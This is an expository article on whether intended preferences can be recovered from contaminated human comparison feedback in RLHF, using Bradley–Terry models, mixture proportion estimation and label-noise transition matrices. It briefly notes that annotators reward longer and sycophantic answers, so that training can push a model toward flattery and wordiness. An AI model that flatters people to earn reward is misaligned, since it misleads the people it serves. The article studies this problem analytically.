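# Can Intended Preferences Be Identified from Contaminated Human Feedback?

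## What it means to recover a preference from feedback

Preference learning means inferring what people want from the judgements they make. Economists estimate what a shorter commute is worth from the routes that travellers choose. Companies that train language models show people two answers to the same question and record which one they pick. This is the first step of reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose usual form Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) lay out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A statistical model then turns the comparisons into a numerical score for each answer (its reward), and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

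The developer wants to recover the intended preference, which is the ranking or utility that people mean their feedback to convey. Contamination is any other process that shapes the feedback, such as error, bias, framing or another person's aims. For example, a tired annotator may click the wrong button, or a long answer may look thorough when it isn't. If contamination affects all of the feedback, and nobody can identify a clean part, it is unclear whether even unlimited feedback would be enough to recover the intended preference.

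### Four ways to get 70%

Suppose people compare two answers to the same question and pick answer A over answer B in 70% of judgements. Answer A is longer and flatters the person who asked, so people may be picking it for those reasons even if it isn't the answer they want.

The set-up is plausible. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that annotators favour longer answers and reward sycophantic ones. The figure also has a real counterpart in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers compared machine-written legal work. The version written to be "excellent", usually also the longer one, won 70.3% of a set of 300 comparisons.

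At least four accounts predict a figure of exactly 70%:

- Everyone mildly prefers A. The answers are close, so verdicts vary with mood and attention, and A comes out ahead seven times in ten.
- Everyone strongly prefers A, but in 30% of judgements the judge slips and records the opposite.
- Nobody thinks A is the better answer. Judges lean towards long answers, and length alone carries A to 70%.
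- The population is divided. Seven people in ten firmly want A, three in ten firmly want B, and all of them report this faithfully.

If the slips account is true, training a model towards A gives everyone the response they prefer. If the length account is true, the same training makes the model wordier without benefiting anyone. If the population is divided, there is no single preference to recover, and a model that always gives A gives three people in ten a response they like less.

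### Identification and estimation

The observed law is the probability distribution of the feedback, which unlimited data would reveal exactly. With one pair of answers and anonymous judgements, it is a single number, here 0.7. Two accounts are observationally equivalent if they yield the same observed law, as all four accounts above do. The intended preference is identified if the observed law and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Otherwise there is an identified set, which contains every preference compatible with that law and those assumptions.

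*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition that suits this problem because the unknown need not be a parameter of a statistical model. The definition starts with all the states of the world considered possible. One function maps each state to what an observer would see, and another maps it to the quantity of interest. The quantity is identified at a particular observation if all the states that produce that observation give it the same value. Here the observation is 0.7, and the preference is not identified because the states that produce 0.7 include "A is much better", "A is no better" and "it depends whom you ask".

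This problem does not depend on sample size. Basse and Bojinov trace the term "identifiability" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished the errors of finite samples from the limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations". With 100 judgements, an observed share of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. With a million, the margin is about a tenth of a point. Collecting more judgements reduces this estimation error, but all four accounts would fit a million judgements as well as they fit a hundred.

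Recording different information can help recover a preference. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this for causal inference with a benchmark that holds a simulated world and its true effect fixed and changes only which variables an estimator is given. Each selection of variables requires its own assumptions and formula to reach the same effect.

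Assumptions can also help, and they are easy to make. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends working out the identified set from the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how far each one shrinks it. She also cites a 1950 warning from Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable. The temptation to do so is strong in preference learning, where convenient models are readily available.

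### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one. But comparisons produce wins and losses, which developers then have to convert into scores. The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) derive it in two ways in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

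Suppose that each answer has a positive strength γ and wins in proportion to its share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

Now write u = log γ and divide top and bottom by γ(A):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))) = σ(u(A) − u(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The alternative derivation models a judge who, on each occasion, perceives the utility of each answer plus a new random disturbance and picks the answer with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then their difference follows a logistic distribution, and A again wins with probability σ(u(A) − u(B)).

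Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the running example, a 70% win rate corresponds to a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The win rate determines only this difference, because adding 100 to both scores leaves it unchanged. With more answers, the scores are determined up to an added constant, provided a chain of comparisons links all the answers. The unknown constant is harmless because ranking two answers to the same question requires only the difference between their scores.

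The size of the disturbances is a more serious problem. Bradley–Terry fixes it by convention. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if the size can vary, comparisons alone no longer determine both the average reward and the noise around it. With Gaussian noise, a 70% win rate fits a utility gap of about 0.52 with noise of size 1 and a gap of 5.2 with noise of size 10 equally well. A mild preference among careful judges can therefore produce the same distribution of choices as a strong preference among erratic ones, and Bradley–Terry assigns both the same score difference.

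Data on a single pair of answers cannot test the model, because the model can fit any win rate. Adding a third answer, C, makes a test possible. Suppose that A beats B in 70% of judgements and B beats C in 70%. The model adds the two score differences, so it predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. Under the slips account, where everyone ranks A above B above C and errs 30% of the time on every pair, A beats C only 70% of the time. Comparing more pairs can therefore rule out some accounts, but not enough of them. A population in which 70% hold that ranking and 30% hold its exact reverse also produces 70% on every pair, so these win rates cannot distinguish slips from division.

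### What a fitted model returns

Real feedback may not follow the Bradley–Terry model at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the usual fitting procedure recovers in that case. They begin with the raw record, a distribution over triplets of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Any such distribution implies a win probability for each pair that meets:

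ω(A over B) = P(A chosen, B rejected) / [P(A chosen, B rejected) + P(B chosen, A rejected)]

Pukdee and colleagues call this the conditional preference distribution and take it to be the preference information that comparison data encode. In the running example, ω is 0.7. The conditional distribution is the observed distribution divided by the frequency of each pairing, and its definition does not refer to quality or intention.

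A Bradley–Terry model can represent ω if and only if the odds on every pair reduce to a ratio h(A)/h(B), where h assigns each answer a positive number. This holds, for instance, if chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two pools. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the chosen pool to its frequency in the rejected pool. Two answers with the same ratio get the same score, even if one was chosen for its length and the other for its quality.

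When the odds do not reduce in this way, fitting with unlimited data still returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the conditional preference distribution. This follows from a proof by Pukdee and colleagues that the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true win probability and the model's. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

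For the three answers with 70% on every pair, if annotators see each pair equally often, the "closest" fit spaces the scores about 0.58 apart and predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. The order is right, but all three probabilities are wrong. The fit also weights each pair by how often it is compared, so if annotators rarely compare A with C, the predictions move towards 70%, 70% and 84%. The recovered scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to show.

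In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues raised the number of triplets from 128 to 131,072. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, the average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8. When it was false, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6, even though the scores approached their theoretical target just as well. Most of the remaining error in the second case comes from misspecification, which a more flexible model could remove, but even a perfect model of ω would return only 0.7.

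### Why every split fits

Let s be the score that governs people's judgements. Suppose that it is the sum of the intended utility u and a bias c that depends on the content of the answer, such as its length or its flattery. Then for any function g of the answer,

s = u + c = (u + g) + (c − g)

Judgements depend on u and c only through their sum, s, so every way of splitting s into u and c fits the data equally well. In the running example, s(A) − s(B) is 0.85. A could be better by 0.85 with no bias, the answers could be equally good with a bias of 0.85 toward A, or B could be better by 1 with a bias of 1.85 toward A. The identified set for u(A) − u(B) is the entire number line, so the data do not determine even which answer people want. Adding more answers does not help here, although it did against the slips account, because the same algebra holds for any number of answers. The same problem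 arises when the data are actions and the unknowns are a reward and a planner, the function that turns a person's reward into behaviour, including any biases.

Even if we restrict g by giving length its own term in the model, we cannot identify the whole bias towards length and subtract it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) study such a model in *BA-DPO*, where the analyst declares one attribute, such as being long, and each annotator has a personal bias towards answers that have it. If the reward of every long answer rises by t and every annotator's bias falls by t, the probability of every judgement stays the same. They prove that, as long as annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the differences between annotators' biases are identified but the average bias is not. We can therefore detect that one annotator likes length more than the others do, but if all of them like it equally, the votes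 look the same as they would if length were worth having.

This loose constant affects training. Ferrara and colleagues built a corpus in which simulated annotators favoured answers signed with certain first names. Standard training raised the share of answers that a small model signed with a woman's name from half to 96%. Their method removed most of this shift by treating the model's behaviour before preference training as zero bias. They acknowledge that this zero is a normative choice and that "the labels do not make it".

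Some biases can be separated from utility without any such choice. Fang and colleagues distinguish features that stay with an item from features that vary between comparisons. The same answer can appear first on the screen for one judge and second for another, so the effect of position shows up in the data. Length stays with the answer, so the model absorbs its effect into the answer's score.

To vary length, Yang and colleagues had lawyers return to pairs they had already judged, keeping the excellent version but replacing its rival with a new one written to be longer. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer side equally in both rounds and nothing else changes, length accounts for about 13 points of the original 20-point lead over chance, and everything else accounts for about 7. The experiment helps show how much length influences these lawyers'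 choices, but not whether that influence is justified. Yang and colleagues do not call the 13 points bias. Longer legal work may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the rival may have changed more than its length.

Even a loose limit on the bias would shrink the identified set. Suppose we can defend the claim that length and flattery shift the score difference by at most 0.5 in either direction. Then u(A) − u(B) lies between 0.35 and 1.35, so people do want A. If the observed share had been 60%, the same limit would have given a range from about −0.1 to 0.9, which doesn't determine the ranking. These comparisons cannot test the limit, because any observed split is consistent with it.

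A clean anchor, meaning a case where the clean answer is known, would go further because comparing that answer with the observed ones reveals the contamination. Such cases are known as anchor points in research on noisy labels. Suppose two answers are known to be equally good, but one has been padded and sweetened to match A, and judges pick it 60% of the time. The bias is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Subtracting it from the observed difference of 0.85 leaves an intended difference of 0.44, which corresponds to a win rate of 61% for A. This calculation assumes that the bias is the same for both pairs. It also requires knowing that the padding added nothing of value, which more comparisons from the same contaminated source would not show. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased.

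## Feedback as a mixture of intended and unintended judgements

An additive bias shifts every judgement, but contamination can also replace some judgements completely and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose that judges read most pairs of answers carefully but, when tired, pick the longer answer without reading either. If we knew how tired judges choose and how often judges are tired, we could subtract the tired judgements from the total, leaving the intended ones.

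Statisticians call the task of finding out how often "mixture proportion estimation". It starts from the equation

F = (1 − κ)G + κH

Here F is the observed distribution of all the feedback, G is the distribution of intended judgements, and H is the distribution of judgements that the contaminating process produces. The mixing share κ is the fraction of feedback that comes from H. The analyst has samples from F and H, but no samples from G alone. In the running example, a developer might approximate H by asking judges to choose between answers after telling them only how long each one is.

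Most work on this problem does not concern preferences. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, apply it to radiation detectors, which record gamma rays from a caesium source mixed with background radiation, and to marketing, where a company has data on past buyers and wants to know what fraction of a new population will buy. The same mathematics can describe human feedback, but its assumptions may not hold there.

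### The largest possible share

Suppose that the contaminating process picks A 90% of the time. The observed 70% is then a weighted average of 90% and the intended rate, so

intended rate for A = (0.7 − 0.9κ) / (1 − κ)

If κ is zero, the intended rate is 70%. It falls to 50% at κ = 0.5, and beyond that people prefer B. At κ = 7/9 the intended rate reaches zero. So even if we know exactly how the contaminating process behaves, we can't tell which answer people want without also knowing κ.

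Data on F and H cannot supply κ without a further assumption, however rich the data are. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, give a short proof, which goes back to a 2010 paper by Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott. Start from the true decomposition, choose any δ between 0 and κ, and regroup the terms:

F = [(1 − κ)G + δH] + (κ − δ)H

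The bracket has total weight 1 − κ + δ. Dividing by that weight gives a probability distribution, G′, so F is also a mixture of G′ and H where H's share is only κ − δ. This only relabels some contaminated judgements as intended ones. For example, if κ is 0.3, the intended rate for A is about 61%. Moving a third of the contamination into the intended component lowers κ to 0.2 and raises the intended rate to 65%, without changing the observed law.

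We can't move as much as we like in the other direction. The intended component is whatever remains after we subtract the contamination,

g(x) = (f(x) − κh(x)) / (1 − κ)

where the small letters are the probabilities (or densities) of an outcome x. Probabilities cannot be negative, so κ can't exceed f(x)/h(x) at any outcome that the contaminating process ever produces. The largest share of H that F could contain is therefore the smallest of these ratios:

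κ(F|H) = min f(x)/h(x)

With continuous data the minimum becomes an infimum, which the ratio may approach without reaching. The identified set for κ runs from zero to κ(F|H). In the running example the ratio is 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 for A and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for B. So κ could be anything from zero to 7/9, and the intended rate for A could be anything from zero to 70%.

### Irreducibility

The standard way to choose one value from this set is to assume irreducibility, meaning that the intended component contains no hidden portion of the contaminating one. Formally, no one can write G as a mixture that includes a positive share of H. To see what this buys, divide the mixture equation by h and take the smallest value on each side:

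κ(F|H) = κ + (1 − κ) κ(G|H)

Irreducibility means that κ(G|H) is zero, so the true share of contamination equals the largest possible share, which we can compute. If irreducibility fails, the same calculation overestimates the contamination by (1 − κ)κ(G|H), and more data doesn't reduce the error.

On a single question with two options, irreducibility absurdly implies that intended judgements are always unanimous, because the largest possible share of contamination is the one at which the intended probability of some option reaches zero. In the running example, κ = 7/9 and nobody who judges as intended ever picks A. If the contaminating process is instead a coin flip, the ratios are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for A and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for B, so κ = 0.6 and everybody intends A. This is the slips account again, since 60% random clicks, half of them landing on B, amount to 30% slips. The same 70% therefore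 implies that intended judgements unanimously favour either B or A, depending on what we assume the contamination is.

Irreducibility is a more reasonable assumption when the data contain an outcome that contaminated judges produce and other judges don't. Suppose the same judges answer a second question, in which one option is long-winded nonsense. The contaminating process picks the nonsense option 90% of the time, and that option wins 27% of all judgements. If nobody intends to choose it, all of those wins are contamination, so 0.9κ = 0.27 and κ = 0.3. If κ is the same on both questions, the intended rate for A on the first is 0.43/0.7, or about 61%.

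The assumption that nobody intends to pick the nonsense is normative. Some judges may pick it because it makes them laugh, or because they find the sensible answer dull. The developer has to decide whether such choices count as preferences or as noise, and the votes look the same either way. If 20% of the judges who choose as intended want the nonsense, κ is only 0.1 and the intended rate for A is about 68%.

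In this example, though, the decision has only a limited effect. The intended probability of choosing the nonsense option can't be negative, so κ is at most 0.27/0.9 = 0.3 whether or not anybody intends that option. The intended rate for A is therefore between 61% and 70%, and people want A whatever the nonsense votes mean.

The ranking does depend on κ being constant across questions. A tired judge may pay more attention when an answer is obvious nonsense. If contamination affects 30% of judgements on the nonsense question but 60% on the ordinary one, the intended rate for A is 40%, so people prefer B. We cannot test whether κ is constant with the data, because we don't know the share of contaminated judgements on the ordinary question.

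We can check one consequence of a mixture with a constant share. If tired judges make up 30% of the feedback and pick the longer answer 90% of the time, every long answer should win at least 27% of its comparisons with shorter ones, however bad it is. If a single long answer won only 5%, the tired judges' share, κ, could be at most about 0.06. Length could still have a large influence if it works as an additive bias, which tips close decisions but barely matters when one answer is terrible. Mixture methods would then find almost no contamination and leave the bias in place.

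### Anchor sets

The nonsense option is an example of an anchor set. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) defines an anchor set as a region to which H assigns at least some fixed probability and G assigns zero. The existence of an anchor set is a stronger condition than irreducibility, which requires only that the ratio g/h get arbitrarily close to zero.

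The two conditions coincide when judges choose from a finite list of options, but they can differ if the record also includes a continuous quantity such as response time. Suppose that contaminated and intended response times (perhaps on a logarithmic scale) follow two bell curves with equal spread and different centres. The ratio then approaches zero in one tail but never reaches it, so irreducibility holds but there is no anchor set. If the intended curve is wider than the contaminated one, even irreducibility fails. This could easily happen, since tired judges may all click within a few seconds while attentive judges take anything from a few seconds to several minutes.

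Blanchard, Lee and Scott showed in 2010 that no estimator of κ(F|H) converges at a guaranteed rate for all distributions. Under the stronger condition that an anchor set exists, a rate can be guaranteed. The algorithm of Ramaswamy and colleagues subtracts a trial share of H from F and measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest probability distribution. This distance stays near zero until the trial share becomes too large, and the estimate is the share at which the distance starts to rise. The procedure estimates the largest possible share of H in F, which is the true share only if irreducibility holds.

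This dependence is easy to overlook. According to *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025), some researchers assume that the share is known. Others use an algorithm formulated without an identifying condition, then add one afterwards to guarantee that its output is well defined.

### When both samples are contaminated

So far the developer has had a pure sample of H. This is optimistic. A judge who sees only the lengths of two answers may not choose as a tired judge does, and a judge working against the clock still notices some of the content. Blanchard and colleagues faced the same difficulty with detectors that have to tell neutrons from gamma rays, because no laboratory source of either is completely free of the other. They therefore studied mutual contamination models, in which each of two observed samples is a mixture of the same two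 unknown components:

F₀ = (1 − π₀)P₀ + π₀P₁

F₁ = (1 − π₁)P₁ + π₁P₀

They prove that the contaminating shares π₀ and π₁ and both components can be identified if the shares add up to less than one and the components are mutually irreducible, meaning that neither is a mixture that includes the other.

However, no pair of samples can provide evidence for or against this assumption, because its conditions always have a solution. Blanchard and colleagues show that, for any two distinct observed distributions, exactly one decomposition satisfies the conditions, namely the one with the most total contamination and the greatest separation between the components.

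In the running example, unhurried judges pick A 70% of the time and hurried judges pick it 90% of the time. Under mutual irreducibility, the solution is that one component always picks A and the other always picks B, with the A-pickers making up 70% of the first sample and 90% of the second. This is the divided population. If we drop mutual irreducibility, an equally valid solution is that neither sample is contaminated and the two groups have different tastes.

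Blanchard and colleagues argue for the extreme solution. They list four properties that one might want from a rule for removing contamination: it should work for every pair of distinct distributions, treat the two samples symmetrically, respond continuously to changes in the shares, and recover the same components after a little extra mixing. Only the rule that selects the mutually irreducible solution has all four. This is a good reason to use that solution as a default when nothing else is known, but a weak reason to believe that it describes a particular group of judges, since the first property requires a rule that ignores whatever we know about them.

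### Weakening irreducibility

Two methods try to do without the assumption. In *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) change the problem into one where the assumption holds. They take a small region, move the part of G that lies there into H, and estimate the share of the enlarged H. The region is then an anchor set, because the new G has no probability there. The new share exceeds the true one by (1 − κ) times the probability that G gave to the region. If that probability is small enough, the estimate is closer to the true share than κ(F|H) is.

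This regrouping works best when judgements have many features, because a small region is then available. A single two-option question has no such region. Suppose that the true share in the running example is 30%. The ordinary method returns 78%. Regrouping reclassifies every intended vote for A as contamination and returns 73%, which is little better.

Zhu and colleagues also found that regrouping moves part of G in theory, but this requires knowing G, so the algorithm moves part of F instead. They prove that the algorithm underestimates the share when irreducibility holds. When irreducibility fails, regrouping can make the estimate better or worse. In their simulated caesium data, where it fails, regrouping cut the average error of one estimator from 0.163 to 0.076 and raised that of another from 0.045 to 0.117.

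Their own condition brings in outside knowledge. Let s be the highest probability, over some set of outcomes, that a judgement with that outcome came from the contaminating process. Then

κ = s × (smallest value of f/h on that set)

Irreducibility is the special case in which the set covers everything H can produce and s = 1. Suppose an audit of the nonsense question found that 95% of the votes for nonsense came from judges who hadn't read the answers. Then κ = 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, and the intended rate for A on the first question is about 62%.

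To apply the condition more generally, Zhu and colleagues discard some observations at random, keeping each with a probability at least as high as the chance that it came from H. They then run an ordinary estimator and scale the result down. If the probabilities are higher than necessary, the estimate may still be too large, but with unlimited data it is never further from the truth than the ordinary estimate. On the caesium data, this reduced the two errors above to 0.042 and 0.013.

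The three kinds of case in which Zhu and colleagues expect irreducibility to fail have close analogues in human feedback:

- Background radiation covers a wider range of energies than caesium does. Intended judgements are also likely to be more varied than those of a judge who always goes for length.
- No customer's profile makes a purchase certain. Similarly, annotation tasks mostly pair two passable answers, and a tired judge's choice between them is usually one that some attentive judge would also make.
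- People under-report conditions such as smoking, so even a definite case may not appear as one in the data. Judges may be just as reluctant to admit that they didn't read the answers, which would spoil an audit based on asking them.

Irreducibility is therefore a poor assumption for ordinary comparisons. It is more defensible for questions that a developer designs to catch inattention, but those are the questions where κ is most likely to differ from its value elsewhere. The condition with s avoids the problem with ordinary comparisons, but it needs an audit that can distinguish contaminated judgements from intended ones on at least some outcomes.

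### Pools with different shares

Another approach uses several pools of feedback that contain the same components in different proportions. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, show how this can work without irreducibility. Instead they assume that two recorded features are independent within a component. (Independence between different judges of the same question is a separate assumption with its own results.)

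In this example, every judge answers two questions. The first offers options A and B, and the second offers C and D, where C is the longer answer. One pool of judges has plenty of time and the other is in a hurry. The first two rows of the table show what the developer observes, and the last two are combinations of those rows.

| | Picks A | Picks C | Picks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisurely pool | 70% | 50% | 39% |
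| Hurried pool | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 × leisurely − hurried | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 2 × hurried − leisurely | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The two choices are correlated in both pools. In the leisurely pool, 39% of judges pick both A and C, whereas independence would give 70% × 50% = 35%, because a judge who picks A is more likely to be one of the tired ones, and so more likely to pick C as well. The choices become independent in the combination r × leisurely + (1 − r) × hurried when r² − r − 2 = 0, so r = 2 or r = −1. These two values give the last two rows of the table, where 60% × 30% = 18% and 90% × 90% = 81%.

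If the answers to the two questions are independent within each component, these rows are the components. One of them makes up two-thirds of the leisurely pool and one-third of the hurried pool. We have then recovered both components and their shares in each pool without a clean judgement of either kind.

We have not recovered which component is intended, because the calculation treats the two alike. Someone has to decide whether the component that picks the longer answer 90% of the time is contamination or a group of users who like detail. If it is a group of users, the table describes two user types and neither is an error.

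### The marginal-independence theorem

*Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) extends this to any number of components. The joint probabilities of the responses to two questions form a table, with a row for each response to one question and a column for each response to the other. If the responses are independent, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the table has rank one. Adding and subtracting several different tables of this kind normally gives a higher rank. So if a combination of the observed pools has rank one, it is probably a single component.

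The theorem replaces "probably" with three conditions:

1. There are at least as many pools as components, and the shares differ enough between pools that one could recover the components if the shares were known.
2. The components that are independent on this pair of questions have sufficiently different response distributions. With two such components, they have to differ on both questions.
3. No combination that includes a dependent component happens to come out independent. Kanamori and colleagues call this "no cancellation".

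Under these conditions, the independent combinations of the pools are exactly the components that are independent on that pair of questions. If every component is independent on at least one pair, not necessarily the same one, the theorem identifies all the components but not which is which.

To estimate the components, Kanamori and colleagues search for combinations whose joint distribution is close to the product of its margins, then check the candidates on data not used in the search. They tested this on measurements of individual blood cells that experts had sorted by hand into populations. From three populations they made three unlabelled pools, each made up of 80% one population and 10% each of the other two. Their method estimated the shares with a relative error of 0.108, compared with 0.443 for an ordinary mixture of Gaussians and 0.182 for a method that applies irreducibility to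 pairs of pools. A method from research on noisy labels, which estimates a transition matrix, did slightly better than theirs, at 0.098. When the pools were more alike, with a 60/20/20 split, their method had the lowest error of the four methods compared, at 0.207.

The results with only two populations were less favourable. Existing methods that rely on conditions like irreducibility had errors as low as 0.014 to 0.031, against 0.039 to 0.207 for the new one. Different types of blood cell carry distinctive markers, so irreducibility is probably close to true for them, and a method that relies on it should have smaller errors. Attentive and tired judges choosing between two passable answers are unlikely to be so distinct.

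### What a test of independence can show

Kanamori and colleagues argue that independence, unlike irreducibility, can be tested. The analyst constructs a combination of the pools and measures whether it is independent. If no combination is, the assumption is wrong. Mutual irreducibility can't be shown to be wrong in this way, because it concerns what is left after removing an unknown amount of a component, and nobody observes either the remainder or the amount.

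Hirose and colleagues turned this into a formal test. In simulations where the features within a component had a correlation of 0.2, the test detected the violation 57% of the time with 500 observations per pool and 99% with 2,000. It raised a false alarm in about 4% of cases. But the test also works only if a non-independent component doesn't lead to some other combination that is independent.

Comparisons with two options are the worst case for this assumption. Kanamori and colleagues argue that accidental independence is rare in large tables, because independence in a table with a rows and b columns requires (a − 1)(b − 1) separate equations to hold. This is unlikely to happen by accident when the equations outnumber the free weights. A pair of questions gives nine equations if each has four options, but only one if each has two. A mixture of two components also has one free weight, so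 the argument doesn't apply to two-option comparisons.

The example above shows how large the error can be when intended choices are not independent. Suppose the true intended rates are still 60% for A and 30% for C, but people who want A tend to want C, so 27% want both instead of 18%. The contaminating process and all the shares stay the same. The developer now sees 45% picking both in the leisurely pool and 63% in the hurried one. Solving for independence gives r = −1, which is still the contaminating process, and r = 3.5. The second solution is a valid distribution in which 45% pick A and nobody picks C. Its choices are independent only because one of them never varies, but it would pass any test of independence. It also changes the verdict on the first question from a majority for A to a majority for B, and raises the estimated contamination in the leisurely pool from 33% to 56%.

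Intended preferences are likely to be linked in this way, since a person who wants detail in one answer will often want it in the next. Asking about unrelated matters, such as the tone of a condolence letter and the accuracy of a tax calculation, would help. So would ratings on several levels or a choice among four answers, because they give larger tables. A third question would also help if intended preferences are independent across all three, because the same combination would then have to make every pair independent.

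Contaminated judgements may be closer to independent, particularly if all tired judges favour length to the same degree. But if the contaminating process is the only independent component, it is also the only one we can recover using the theorem, and finding its share of each pool still requires irreducibility.

The pools must also differ only in their shares of intended and unintended judgements. A hurried workforce and a leisurely one may have different tastes. A developer could avoid this problem by randomly assigning judges from the same group to short or long deadlines. But the deadline might change how contaminated judges choose, as well as how many there are. If hurried judges pick the longer answer, while judges with time to spare get bored and pick the more flattering one, the mixture has three components, and two pools are not enough to separate them.

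## Noisy labels and what anchor points supply

Mixture methods separate the judgements that come from the intended process from those that don't. Research on noisy labels assumes instead that every judgement has a true label, but that the recorded label is sometimes wrong. This generalises the slips account. A judge who wants A may record B, or the reverse, at unknown rates.

The transition matrix lists, for each true label, the probability of each recorded label. With two answers it contains two unknowns, the flip rates ρ₊ and ρ₋:

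| | Records A | Records B |
|---|---|---|
| Intends A | 1 − ρ₊ | ρ₊ |
| Intends B | ρ₋ | 1 − ρ₋ |

Call the share of judgements that intend A the clean rate. A recorded vote for A comes either from a judge who intended A and didn't slip or from a judge who intended B and did, so

observed rate = (1 − ρ₊) × clean rate + ρ₋ × (1 − clean rate)

= ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × clean rate

Flips squeeze the clean rates, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, into a band between ρ₋ and 1 − ρ₊. If we know both flip rates, we can undo the squeeze:

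clean rate = (observed rate − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

This fails only if the flip rates add up to one, because then every question has the same observed rate whatever people want.

A single question gives one equation with three unknowns. The standard remedy is to assume that the flip rates depend only on the item's true label, so they are the same for every question. A question with a known answer then provides information about all the others.

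### Reading the flip rates from anchor points

An anchor point is an item whose true label is certain. If everyone intends A, the clean rate is 1 and the observed rate is 1 − ρ₊. If everyone intends B, the observed rate is ρ₋. One anchor of each kind therefore determines the whole matrix.

Suppose that slips are equally likely in both directions (ρ₊ = ρ₋ = ρ) and that, over many questions, the observed rates range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the questions at the two ends are anchors, then ρ = 0.2. In the running example, the observed 70% then corresponds to a clean rate of (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 83%.

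Often nobody knows which items are anchors. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which assumes that the data contain an anchor for each label and picks the item with the highest observed rate for that label. In the example, this method gives the largest flip rate that the data allow. If the true flip rate is 10% and the clean rates run only from 12.5% to 87.5%, the observed rates still run from 20% to 80%. The clean rate for A is then 75%, but the method gives 83%.

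More data don't correct this error. De Juan and colleagues estimate each column of the matrix from a subset of items chosen to share the same recorded label as often as possible. They prove that the error is at most a bias plus a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow. The bias depends on how far the purest items fall short of being anchors, and it never disappears if no items come arbitrarily close.

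Flip rates are closely related to the mixing shares of the previous section. Take 600 judgements in the example with ρ = 0.2. About 500 judges intend A, and 100 of them slip. The other 100 intend B, and 20 of them slip. The record therefore shows 420 votes for A and 180 for B. The flip rate ρ₊ is the fraction of judges intending A who slipped, 100 out of 500. Mixture estimation targets the inverse rate, the fraction of recorded votes for B that came from judges who intended A. This is 100 out of 180, so most of the votes for B came from people who wanted A. Bayes' rule converts one rate into the other:

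ρ₊ = P(intended A | recorded B) × P(recorded B) / P(intended A)

= 0.56 × 0.30 / 0.83 ≈ 0.20

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) gives the conversion for any number of labels. The conversion needs no extra information, because the inverse rates and the recorded shares determine the share of judges who intended each answer. Assuming that anchors exist therefore identifies the same rates as assuming irreducibility, which requires only that items come arbitrarily close to being anchors.

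### What remains without anchors

If we drop the anchors from the example but keep the symmetric flip rate, ρ can't lie between 0.2 and 0.8, because the question observed at 20% would then have a clean rate below 0% or above 100%. Any value from 0 to 0.2 fits, so the clean rate for A is between 70% and 83%. If the two flip rates may differ, each can take any value from 0 to 0.2, and the range for A widens to between 63% and 88%.

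Flip rates in a mirror range, from 0.8 to 1, also fit the data. At these rates, most labels are reversed and the clean rate for A is between 17% and 30%. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the usual assumption that excludes this range, ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. In the running example, it means that a judge who intends A is more likely to record A than a judge who intends B is. The data can't test this assumption, because swapping the true labels and reversing the flips leaves the distribution of the observed data unchanged.

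*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) encounters the same symmetry in jointly learning a reward and a level of trust in each expert. Its method starts with equal trust in all experts, so that a reliable majority pulls the reward towards the true ranking rather than its reverse. Assuming a reliable majority is reasonable when errors are accidental, but the assumption would fail if most experts shared a bias.

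If we accept that flips are symmetric and ρ is below one half, the ranking is safe. Subtracting one half from each side of the equation gives

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2ρ) × (clean rate − ½)

The factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the flips shrink the majority without reversing it. A developer who only wants to know which of two answers people prefer doesn't need to know ρ.

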